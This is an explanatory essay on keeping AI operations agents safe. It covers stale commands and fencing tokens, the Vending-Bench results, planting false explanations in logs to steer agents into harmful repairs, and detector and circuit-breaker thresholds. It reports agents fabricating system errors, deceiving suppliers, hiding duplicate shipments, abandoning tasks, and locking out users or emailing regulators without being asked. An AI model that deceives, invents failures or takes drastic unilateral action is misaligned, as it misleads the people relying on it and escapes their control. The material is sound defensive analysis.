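The bank only has to look up a key, which adds very little delay. The agent can retry without first finding out what went wrong, but it still needs a retry limit to avoid overloading the bank's already strained servers.

The key has to identify the payment, not the attempt. If a model retries by making a new tool call, and the software creates a new key for every call, the bank will treat the retry as a separate payment. If the software instead builds the key from the merchant's name and the amount, the bank will ignore a second, genuine payment of $500 to the same merchant. An invoice number is safer if each invoice calls for exactly one payment. The protection ends when the bank deletes its record of the key, so a retry a month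 later might pay again.

If the bank doesn't accept keys, the agent can look for the payment in the account history before retrying. This is better than retrying blindly, but the original order may still be in a queue and go through after the agent has checked. The company would then have to recover the second payment.

Some commands are idempotent. "Set the number of servers to four" is safe to repeat, while "add a server" isn't. But even idempotent commands can do harm if they arrive late. If an agent sends the same command to block an account twice, and an engineer unblocks the account before the second copy arrives, the customer is blocked again.

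### Commands from a superseded controller

The company might keep a standby agent that takes over when the main one has been silent for thirty seconds. But silence doesn't prove the main agent has failed. Suppose it decides to move all traffic to the second data centre, then freezes for a minute before sending the command. The standby takes over, finds a fault in the second data centre, and keeps traffic in the first. When the main agent resumes, it sends its old command and moves every customer to the faulty data centre.

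Engineers usually put one controller in charge by giving it a *lease*, a lock that expires unless the holder renews it. Kleppmann shows that a command can still arrive after the lease has expired, even if the main agent checks the lease just before sending it. The agent could freeze between the check and the command, or the network could delay the command.

His solution is a *fencing token*, a number that rises each time a controller takes the lease. In his example, one client gets token 33 and pauses. Another gets token 34 and writes to a storage server, which records the number. When the paused client resumes and sends its write with token 33, the server rejects it. In the payment example, the traffic router would likewise reject the main agent's old command. The standby should present its token to the router as soon as it takes over, because the router can't reject the old number until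 it has received a higher one.

Checking a fencing token means comparing two numbers, which takes almost no time. Fencing can even shorten the total delay, because a mistaken takeover does less harm, so the company can use a shorter timeout. But every resource the controllers use has to check the token, and an outside bank or an ordinary website usually won't. According to the documentation of etcd, a program that many systems use for leases, the resource must also do this check there, since pauses can make a lease expire while its holder is still working.

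Adding more lock servers doesn't remove the need for fencing. Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, in which a client needs locks from three of five servers. If one client holds locks on servers A, B and C, and C's clock jumps forward, the lock on C expires early. A second client can then lock C, D and E, so both clients have a majority. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann acknowledged that it made some good points but kept his conclusion.

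### Vending-Bench

Language models made a simple timing error in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early test of long-running agents. Each model ran a simulated vending machine business five times. The agent started each run with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered goods by email, set prices, and sent instructions to a sub-agent that stocked the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

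After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. Models often treated the goods as delivered on the morning of that date, although delivery could come later in the day. They told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported errors because the goods weren't there. The agent could have waited for the delivery confirmation email or checked the inventory again later.

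In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet interpreted these errors as a system failure. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the run. It wrote to a nonexistent support team, then declared the business closed. The normal $2 fee continued, and the model, believing the business was closed, reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. It then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent increasingly extreme legal threats, eventually giving the supplier one second to pay. Gemini 2.0 Flash made a similar error but recovered after noticing that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock.

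These breakdowns happened even in models that were otherwise good at the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales.

Backlund and Petersson asked whether the agents failed because they ran out of memory. Each model could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, although it could also save notes. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was 0.167. That figure is weak evidence, because removing one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that full memory causes failure, since a model that uses more messages per simulated day tends to reach both points sooner.

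The timing of the failures is better evidence. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. GPT-4o mini also did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000. So the researchers seem right that full memory cannot be the whole explanation, although a model may still have forgotten particular orders.

### Later versions and newer models

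The second version of the benchmark runs for a simulated year. It adds delayed and failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and refund requests, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. On the leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, GPT-6 Astra ends the year with $15,515 on average and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. A model that gave up after two weeks would finish with no more than its original $500 or so, so these averages suggest that early collapses have become rare among the best models. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, which leaves the models a lot of room for improvement.

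The final balance doesn't show how often a model still mistakes an expected delivery for a completed one. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Suppliers therefore can't rely on the receiving agent to report duplicate shipments, and need their own protection against duplicates.

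Newer models can also misread missing data. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk with the same name as the benchmark, Petersson (2026) described a real café in Stockholm managed by GPT-5.5. When the team asked the agent to justify the opening hours, it said they were the best choice because there were no sales outside those hours. The café had never been open at any other time, so the sales records couldn't show whether anyone would have come.

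## False signals: faults, planted data and misread evidence

A late message was at least true when someone sent it. Other signals are false from the start, and expiry times and sequence numbers don't catch them, because a false reading can be fresh and in the right order. At the payment company, a false picture can reach the agent or its safeguards in four ways:

- A monitoring probe breaks and reports that the service is down.
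- An outsider gets misleading text into the service's logs.
- The agent reports an error that never happened.
- Every reading is accurate, but the agent draws the wrong conclusion.

Faults, planted data and misread evidence need different safeguards. A spare probe makes up for a broken one, for example, but it doesn't help if the agent misreads both.

### Broken sensors and monitors

A broken monitor may stop reporting, repeat its last reading or report an extreme value. Missing data is dangerous when software treats it as a sign that nothing is wrong. Suppose the payment agent works out the error rate by counting error lines in a log. If the program that collects the logs crashes, the count falls to zero and the service appears to have no errors. An agent that had just restarted the service would conclude that the restart had worked.

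A monitor can send a *heartbeat*, a short message at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report, so that the agent's software doesn't mistake silence for good health. To catch frozen or extreme readings, the software can run *plausibility checks*, which compare a reading with what is possible or usual. Response times always vary a little, so one that hasn't changed for an hour probably comes from a stuck probe. An error rate of 100% can't be right if customers' payments are still going through.

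Plausibility checks are fast and need no language model, but readings from real emergencies also look implausible. A rule that discards any response time above ten times the normal value would have discarded the most important reading in Microsoft's demonstration, where responses were thirty times slower than normal. Taking a second measurement is safer than discarding an odd reading. Plausibility checks also do little against someone who plants false values within the normal range.

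### Misleading text in operational logs

Operations agents rely on *telemetry*, the logs, measurements and request records that a computer system produces about itself. Outsiders can write to some of it. When a request fails, a web service usually records what the visitor asked for, such as the name of a page that doesn't exist, so any visitor can put a few words into its logs.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, misled operations agents by planting false explanations in logs. They sent faulty requests containing a false explanation of the resulting errors and a matching repair. The requests caused enough errors (more than 100 in a minute) to set off an alert. The alert started the agent, which found the explanation in the logs while investigating. The attack needed no password and no knowledge of which agent or model the company used.

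The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, the second of which adds workflow supervision and lessons from past failures. Each design ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and managed three demonstration applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service). The planted repairs were to install software from the attacker's source, return to a version with a known security hole, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

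The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the trials. A trial counted if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's, whether or not it was carried out. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand.

| Condition | Share of trials in which the agent chose the harmful repair |
|---|---|
| Social network / online shop / hotel booking | 97% / 92% / 82% |
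| GPT-4o / GPT-4.1 | 96% / 84% |
| Return to a vulnerable version / either of the other repairs | 93% / 88% |

The hotel service did better mainly by accident. It recorded only the addresses of requested pages, and the formatting of web addresses garbled the planted text. The attack also succeeded less often against the newer model. Even with the more careful Flash design, GPT-4.1 failed most of the time. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't indicate how often the attack would succeed against current models.

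Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard *prompt injections*, which are planted instructions to drop the current task and do something else. None of them worked, even in the combination that was easiest to attack, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about 54% of these runs. The false explanation probably succeeded because it answered the question the agent was already working on. They also tested three prompt-injection detectors. Two missed every false explanation, and the third caught 15%.

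In another 43% of the prompt-injection runs, the agent ignored the planted orders but usually proposed a repair for the errors that the researchers' requests had caused. An outsider can therefore provoke unnecessary repairs just by sending requests that cause errors.

A person who reviews the repair may also miss the deception. The agents often added true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server software, and these make the false diagnosis look well researched.

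### Removing or screening outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes text written by outsiders before the agent reads it. To find the fields that outsiders can write to, the defenders send requests containing a harmless marker word before deployment, then search all the telemetry for it. The software builds a template for each kind of entry. Once deployed, it replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors.

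When they repeated the attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. That result partly reflects the test's design, because the defence searched for writable fields with the same tools the attack used to reach them. Any field those tools miss would remain unprotected, and some telemetry may have too little structure for a template. The defence also doesn't cover other routes of attack, such as a compromised tool.

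Pasquini and colleagues tested whether the defence made the agent less successful at 12 diagnosis and repair tasks when there was no attack, running each task three times with the defence and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks couldn't show whether the defence reduced its success. All 12 tasks also involved only two faults, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user. If a customer's name contained a character that crashed the payment form, the label would hide the cause from the agent, though engineers could still read the original entry.

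A less drastic approach is to keep the text but separate data from instructions, so that the model analyses log lines and never obeys them. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) puts a screening step in front of a security agent. The screening step lets through log lines that describe an attack and blocks those that contain orders to the model. It caught 189 of 200 hostile inputs and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without it, the same model recognised 50 of the 200 hostile inputs.

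With the screen, the median check took about 14 seconds, compared with 0.3 without it, which gives the other signals time to go stale. Putting a small, fast model in front of the screen cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58% of the hostile inputs. Those inputs came from published collections of harmful requests, some of them disguised, whereas an explanation like the ones Pasquini and colleagues planted contains no obvious order to the model. The 94.5% success rate may therefore not carry over to such explanations.

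### Agents that invent errors

An agent can also be the source of the false signal. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) began with an incident at JPMorgan, where all three researchers work. A tester told a banking agent running on GPT-4o that its connection would "die" unless it gave up some information. The agent replied with a realistic software error, including a memory address, and produced two more when the tester pressed it. According to the researchers, none of these errors had occurred. The agent went back to normal when the tester offered a one-time password instead.

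They suspected that the agent's rules had left it no acceptable answer. It had to help with billing, but it could not drop its assigned character, reveal its rules, or open billing data before checking a password. To test this, they built a GPT-4o agent that could never reach the information a customer wanted, and had a second model play the increasingly frustrated customer. They then ruled out the agent's truthful explanations one by one, such as admitting to being an AI or blaming company policy.

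In 420 turns at the lower levels of pressure, the researchers counted no invented system failures. The agent instead leaked data from its instructions or dropped its character. They also ran eight 60-turn sessions at two higher levels, and the agent invented failures in six of them. Each of those six sessions had between 1 and 30 turns with invented failures, for a total of 85 out of 480 turns across all eight sessions. In a separate run at the lower of these two levels, the agent blamed a slow hand-off from the customer record system to a billing module, although its instructions mentioned no such module.

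These inventions were partly prompted. Each level adds to the previous one, and the lower levels had allowed the agent to give plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of excuse. At the higher of the two levels, the agent's simulated screen also showed fragments of error messages, which the agent completed into full error codes. The study covers one older model, so it shows that an agent can do this but not how often deployed agents do.

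Even occasional invented failures are a problem for a circuit breaker that counts errors reported by the agent. In five of the eight sessions, the agent invented a failure on at least five turns. Fowler's sample breaker trips after five failures, so if it added up these reports, it would cut off a working billing system. The engineers would then look for a fault in the billing system, although the conflict was in the agent's rules. An agent that reports success after a failed call can cause the opposite error by keeping the count at zero.

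The breaker might also have trouble resetting if it relied on the agent to report that the system had recovered. Rodríguez and colleagues gave the agent the correct billing data partway through six conversations. It used the data when it hadn't yet invented anything, and partly used it after one invention. In the other four conversations, where it had already made two or more inventions, it ignored the data and kept inventing. They ran each condition only once, so the pattern is tentative.

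The breaker should instead count failures recorded by the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, since that software can detect whether the billing system responded. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest having a second model compare the agent's claims with this record, but haven't tested the idea. It would also help to give the agent a truthful way to decline to answer. In a version with five banking roles, the compliance officer was the only one that didn't invent failures at the lower of the two high-pressure levels. Its formal manner let it reply that it was "not authorised to comment".

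### True data, wrong conclusion

Koutidis and colleagues' security agent made mistakes of a different kind in a live test on 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. The agent proposed 41 actions. For repeated attempts to guess a password, it proposed 36 blocks of the attacker's network address, all correct. For an attack that had started a malicious process, it rightly proposed stopping the process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. In the remaining attack, someone was misusing a valid account, and the agent proposed blocking the attacker's address four times when it should have disabled the account.

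All the alerts accurately described the simulated attacks, so more reliable sensors or cleaner logs would not have helped. In the account case, the agent seems to have acted on the most prominent detail in the log, and the thief could have continued from another address. An independent check has to cover both whether the evidence is true and whether it supports the particular action.

### Agents that act against people

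Misreading evidence is most serious when an agent takes it as proof of wrongdoing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the safety report published with the model, describes tests in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had command-line access and its standing instructions encouraged initiative, it frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

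In one simulation, the model managed information for a pharmaceutical company and found apparent plans to hide deaths and injuries in a drug trial. It had been instructed to follow its conscience, even against normal procedures. In response to a loosely related question, it emailed its findings to US regulators and copied in a news organisation before the user could intervene.

Anthropic said that such reporting might be appropriate in principle, but could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. It also searched 414 test conversations for drastic actions that nobody had directly asked for, and found 58 for Opus 4 and 36 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and drastic actions included more than reporting people, so the counts are weak evidence of how often either model would report people in ordinary use.

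Models other than Opus 4 have also done this. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool that uses AI agents to test other models, and in tests of 14 models, the behaviours it drew out included reporting wrongdoing. To study this further, Anthropic gave models routine tasks in fictional organisations and hid signs of wrongdoing among the documents. Whether a model reported the wrongdoing depended heavily on how much freedom its instructions gave it and on whether the organisation's leaders were involved.

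Some models tried to report acts that the documents described as harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread fees in *Vending-Bench* and reported them to the FBI. Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the scenarios more realistic to reduce this.

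*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes WhistleBench, a test that also counts unauthorised file writes as reporting and varies the moral framing, instructions and available tools. The paper cites high refusal rates for Anthropic's models on a set of tasks that includes surveillance. However, in its own experiments, rewording the instructions brought surveillance behaviour back, so a company can't rely on refusals alone.

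### Intervening, or raising a concern and stopping

The drug trial shows why someone might want an agent to intervene. The documents gave a date for destroying the original data, patients were at risk, and telling the user might have warned the people responsible. An agent may be the only one to read all the relevant files. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) adds that reporting by machines could help users who can't see what a company does with their data. It describes a process in which a complaint that has no effect goes first to an auditor and finally to the user and regulators.

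An agent usually sees only part of the evidence. A document that looks like a plan for fraud could be a training exercise, a rejected draft or a forgery, and the agent often can't check with anyone before acting. Outsiders can also plant evidence. Someone who wanted a competitor locked out might only need to get a convincing document into the agent's files. *Whistleblowing and the machine* warns that attackers could exploit a reporting channel to obtain confidential information. It also points out that an agent has at least two masters, its producer and its user, so it may be unclear on whose behalf it should report.

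In its constitution for Claude (January 2026), which describes how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It favours rules when errors would be very serious, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. All three conditions seem to apply to accusing a person on the basis of documents. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage saying that when Claude declines to help, it may keep its reasons to itself but should be open about declining, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

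Raising a concern and stopping seems the better default. If the agent is wrong, the company loses some working time, whereas nobody can take back an accusation sent to a newspaper. However, the person who hears the concern may be the wrongdoer. A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who else the agent may contact, such as its compliance department, though that doesn't help if the whole leadership is involved.

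The payment agent can still block accounts under this default, because the company has authorised that action for a defined purpose and an employee can reverse it. The company has not authorised the agent to email the police about a customer.

### Recording where a signal came from

A *provenance* record shows where a signal came from and who could have changed it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and *hashes* with pointers to the full data, because keeping complete copies of long runs is expensive. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code.

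A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a log entry since the software recorded it, but not that the entry is true. The entries that Pasquini and colleagues planted came from the web server, so their hashes would have matched. A label showing that an outsider wrote part of the entry would be more useful. The company could then let such text start an investigation but not determine the repair.

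The label also has to carry over into summaries. If one agent turns a planted explanation into a diagnosis and another carries out the repair, the second agent may never see that the explanation came from an untrusted source. The software could prevent this by giving every summary the least trusted label among its inputs, but this cautious rule would also mark many harmless summaries as untrusted.

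Provenance also helps engineers find what went wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that divided fault diagnosis into four recorded stages, so engineers could see which stage had failed and rerun the work from there.

### A second source with a different feed

Before acting on an important signal, the agent's software can check it against a second source, which should not share the first one's feed. If two dashboards read from the same log collector, a single fault or planted entry can make both wrong. The same problem arises when the second source is a language model that reads the same logs, or a manager who reads only the agent's summary.

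For the payment service, the number of payments the bank has settled would be a better check on a high error rate, because an outsider who fills the logs with failed requests doesn't reduce that number. If the logs show an outage but payments are settling normally, the agent has a reason to wait. But the bank's figures may arrive several minutes late, so they can't confirm an outage that has just begun.

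A second source can confirm a problem without confirming its explanation. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, the errors were real, and any accurate monitor would have counted them. The software needed to test the supposed cause, for example by checking whether the server lacked the feature reported missing in the planted text. How much a second source should add to the agent's confidence depends on how often both sources fail together.

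### A closed list of repairs

Some false signals will get through all of these checks, so it also makes sense to limit what an agent can do when it believes one. Koutidis and colleagues' agent can't write commands. It chooses from a closed list: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the company has prepared. The agent supplies only the target, and ordinary software then makes three checks:

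1. The action must be on the list.
2. The target must have the right form, such as a valid network address.
3. The finished command must use an approved program and contain no characters that could smuggle in another command.

The software also limits how many actions it takes at once and how soon it repeats an action on the same target. None of the three harmful repairs described by Pasquini and colleagues is on its list of permitted actions, so it would reject all three, however convincing the planted explanation, unless one of the company's own scripts allowed them.

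An action can pass the checks and still be wrong. The researchers say the second check would have rejected the badly chosen process in the live test, because the target had the wrong form. It would not have rejected the four address blocks, which were valid actions but didn't solve the problem. No action ran in the experiment, because the researchers had set the system to require a person's approval. An action on the list can also do damage if the agent picks the wrong valid target, for instance by disabling an honest user's account.

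A short list also rules out useful repairs. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that installing security updates or restoring an earlier configuration would need a longer list or a person's approval. The payment agent has to be able to revert releases, but returning to an older version was the attack that worked most often. The company can keep this repair on the list if the agent can't choose the version. An attacker can do much less with "return to the last version that passed its security checks" than with "install version X".

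Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, turn this into a general scheme with several levels of autonomy. They define level k as

A_k = (tools that read, tools that change things, checks the agent can't bypass)

A level that adds tools for changing things should also add stricter checks. A survey of 185 sources found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data or diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run repairs, which can do the most damage when they act on a false signal.

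## Deciding when a signal justifies a protective action

A fresh, genuine signal can still leave doubt about whether an action is harmful. The right balance between false trips and missed trips depends on how much harm each causes.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes through, and C the cost of stopping a harmless action. Assume that a stop prevents the whole loss and costs nothing if the action really was harmful. The expected costs are then

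cost of stopping = (1 − p) × C

cost of not stopping = p × L

Stopping is cheaper when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C/(C + L)

This applies a general rule for classifiers from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Many classifiers use a threshold of 50% by default, which is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is probably wrong for its example of credit decisions.

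Suppose the payment company's agents take 100,000 actions a day. Ten of them are harmful, and each of those would cost $100,000. If a needless stop costs $500 in staff time and lost business, the threshold probability of harm for stopping an action is 500/100,500, or about 0.5%. If a needless stop costs $5,000, perhaps because it interrupts all payments for a few minutes, the threshold is 4.8%. Both are far below 50%, so it can make sense to stop an action that is almost certainly harmless.

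The company can only estimate L. When C is small, the threshold is roughly C/L, so overestimating L by a factor of ten makes the threshold about ten times too low.

### Why most alarms are false

Now suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions, and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged action is harmful is

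9/(9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Most of the alarms are false because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, not because the detector is bad. At C = $500, the company should still act on the alarms, because 0.9% of them are correct, which is above the threshold of 0.5%. The stops prevent $900,000 of losses a day and cost $500,000. At C = $5,000, they cost $5 million to prevent the same losses, so the company should not act on the alarms.

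Published tests of agent detectors tend to hide how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors gave a hijacked run a higher score than a harmless run about 88% of the time. From its measured error rates, they calculated that only 7.6% of its alarms would be true if 2% of runs were hijacked, and only 0.4% if 0.1% of runs were.

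The share of alarms that are true also depends on the kind of harmless work the agents do. If 2% of runs were hijacked, 11.7% of the detector's alarms would be true if the other runs were all ordinary, but only 3.9% if they all looked suspicious. Abbasi and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to run AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves the user's goal. It flagged 3.8% of harmless runs in AgentDojo and 31.3% of those in a synthetic benchmark that included suspicious-looking harmless runs. A company therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own agents' work.

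Exact rules, such as "no purchase without recorded consent", can avoid many false alarms, but they cover only the violations someone thought to write down. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports a rule-based monitor that raised no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations per case study. The true rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean 6,000 false alarms a day at the payment company. Zheng and colleagues cite other monitors with formal rules that caught most attacks but also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

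### Combining detectors

The company can reduce false alarms by requiring several detectors to agree. Suppose it has three, each with the same quality as the one above, and their mistakes are independent. If both of two must agree, they catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful actions and flag 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless ones. If any two of three are enough, they catch

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

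The same calculation for harmless actions gives about 0.03%. The daily costs below include both the harm that gets through and the needless stops.

| Rule for stopping an action | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Alarms that are true | Daily cost, C = $500 | Daily cost, C = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | – | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One detector | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% | $600,000 | $5,100,000 |
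| Either of two | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% | $1,005,000 | $9,959,000 |
| Both of two | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | $195,000 | $240,000 |
| Two of three | 9.7 | 30 | 25% | $43,000 | $177,000 |

Stopping when two of three detectors raise an alarm costs the least at either price. This rule catches more real problems than a single detector and raises about 3% as many false alarms. Stopping when either of two detectors raises an alarm costs slightly more than having no detectors, even at C = $500.

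These gains depend on the detectors making different mistakes, but detectors that read the same data often make the same ones. Suppose all three use a feed of customer records that is sometimes stale, and the stale records make 0.5% of harmless actions look harmful to all three at once. Each detector still flags 1% of harmless actions, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem. But all three now raise the same 500 or so false alarms a day, and voting removes none of them. Under the two-of-three rule, false alarms rise from 30 to about 507 a day, and the share of alarms that are true falls from 25% to 1.9%. At C = $5,000, acting on the alarms would lose money again.

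At C = $5,000, the two-of-three rule costs more than it saves once the shared feed causes more than about a sixth of each detector's false alarms. If the feed caused all of the detectors' mistakes, three detectors would be no better than one.

Pairing a good detector with a weak one also doesn't help much. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested detectors on agents that other parties try to recruit into leaking information. When a halt required two detectors to agree, the pair missed leaks that the better one would have caught alone, because the other, which checked only the text, missed most leaks at strict settings. If one detector catches 90% of harmful actions and the other catches 30%, requiring both to agree catches only 27%, assuming their misses are independent.

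### Repeated evidence

When a fault persists, software can collect evidence from one detector over several actions instead of using several detectors. Suppose the day's ten harmful actions come one after another from a single malfunctioning agent. The software halts the agent when the detector's flags meet a rule, and also blocks the action whose flag met it. The rule can be a *consecutive count*, which requires several flags in a row, or a *sliding window*, which requires a certain number of flags among the most recent actions.

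| Halt the agent after | Harmful actions completed first | False trips a day | Daily cost, C = $500 | Daily cost, C = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 0.1 | 1,000 | $511,000 | $5,011,000 |
| Two flags in a row | 1.3 | 10 | $140,000 | $185,000 |
| Two flags in the last three actions | 1.2 | 20 | $133,000 | $223,000 |
| Three flags in a row | 2.7 | 0.1 | $271,000 | $272,000 |

Requiring another flag before tripping greatly reduces false trips but delays detection. Waiting for three flags in a row almost eliminates false trips, but it costs more than waiting for two because more harm occurs before the breaker trips. The best rule also depends on C, the cost of a false trip. The sliding window is slightly cheaper than two flags in a row when a false trip costs $500, but more expensive when it costs $5,000.

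The rules that need more than one flag suit lasting faults, such as an outage or an agent stuck in a loop. They would not help if the ten harmful actions were scattered through the day, because each would have harmless actions on either side. They also don't suit a single large transfer to a thief, which needs an immediate decision.

A *cumulative sum* is more flexible than counting flags. The software keeps a running score, S, and updates it after every action:

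new S = max(0, old S + w)

The weight w is the logarithm of how much likelier a result is for a harmful action than for a harmless one. For this detector, w is ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.5 after a flag and ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.3 after an action without one. Harmless actions keep bringing the score back to zero, while a run of flags raises it past a threshold. With a threshold of 6.5, the rule is the same as tripping on two flags in the last three actions. The method is more useful with detectors that give graded scores, because many weak signs can then add up to a trip even if none would justify one alone.

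All of this assumes that false flags occur independently, but in practice they cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* used a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of the agents' runs would have contained at least one, but only 59% did, because some runs had several. Clustering makes it more likely that one unusual but harmless job triggers two or three flags in a row. The false-trip figures in the table are therefore probably too low, and a company would need to measure false trips per job as well as per action.

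*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor of this accumulating kind, which measures how often an agent loops. It ignores the beginning of each run, when there is little to measure. On recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, a strict threshold produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. A looser threshold caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were true. The paper recommends the strict threshold for automatic resets and the looser one for alerting a person. This fits the cost formula, because a needless alert usually does less harm than a needless reset. On two other datasets the monitor tripped too often, because its model of the agent's behaviour was too coarse to distinguish kinds of failure.

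### Separate thresholds for tripping and resetting

The software also needs a rule for when to resume after a trip. Suppose it cuts off the payment agent when the service's error rate rises above 5% and reconnects it when the rate falls below 5%. If the rate wavers around 5%, the agent will lose and regain access every few minutes, perhaps halfway through a repair. Engineers avoid this by setting a lower threshold for resetting, such as below 2% for ten minutes, and call the gap between the two thresholds *hysteresis*. A wider gap prevents more switching but keeps the agent offline for longer after a real recovery or a false trip, which raises C.

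The signal that tripped a circuit breaker may not be suitable for deciding when to reset it. If the software halts an agent because too many of its actions were flagged, new flags stop because the agent is no longer acting, whether or not anyone has fixed it. The software needs other evidence before restarting the agent, such as a successful test action whose effects are harmless.

### When to wait for better evidence

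Suppose the detector has just flagged an action, so the chance that it is harmful is 0.9%. The software could ask a second, independent detector of the same quality and stop the action only if both agree. But this takes time. Let g be the probability that a truly harmful action does its damage before the second detector answers. The expected costs per alarm are:

| Choice | C = $500 | C = $5,000 |
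|---|---|---|
| Stop now | $496 | $4,955 |
| Let the action through | $892 | $892 |
| Wait for the second detector | $94 + $803 × g | $139 + $803 × g |

At C = $500, waiting is better than stopping immediately if g is below 50%. At C = $5,000, stopping immediately costs so much that the software would let the action through if it couldn't wait, and waiting is better than letting it through unless g is above about 94%. Waiting doesn't help if the second detector reads the same faulty feed, or if none of its possible results would change the decision.

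The software can often hold the action while it waits. In that case g is zero, and the only added harm comes from delaying legitimate work. That harm is small when a bank transfer is held for a minute, but it can be large when the agent is trying to restart a failed service. Before releasing the action, the software should also check that the facts behind it are still current.

### When the protective action doesn't help

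The cost formula assumes that stopping always prevents the harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail, then either undid the agent's last action or gave it a warning. If r is the share of failing tasks that this rescues and d is the share of successful tasks that it ruins, interventions raise the success rate only when

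p > d/(r + d)

Here p is the agent's usual failure rate. The formula is the earlier one with d in place of C and r in place of L.

The predictor distinguished failures from successes well, giving a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 94% of the time. But on a question-answering benchmark, the interventions cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38.5% even in the best of four set-ups. Another model's rate stayed at about 70% in its best set-up because that agent coped better with being interrupted.

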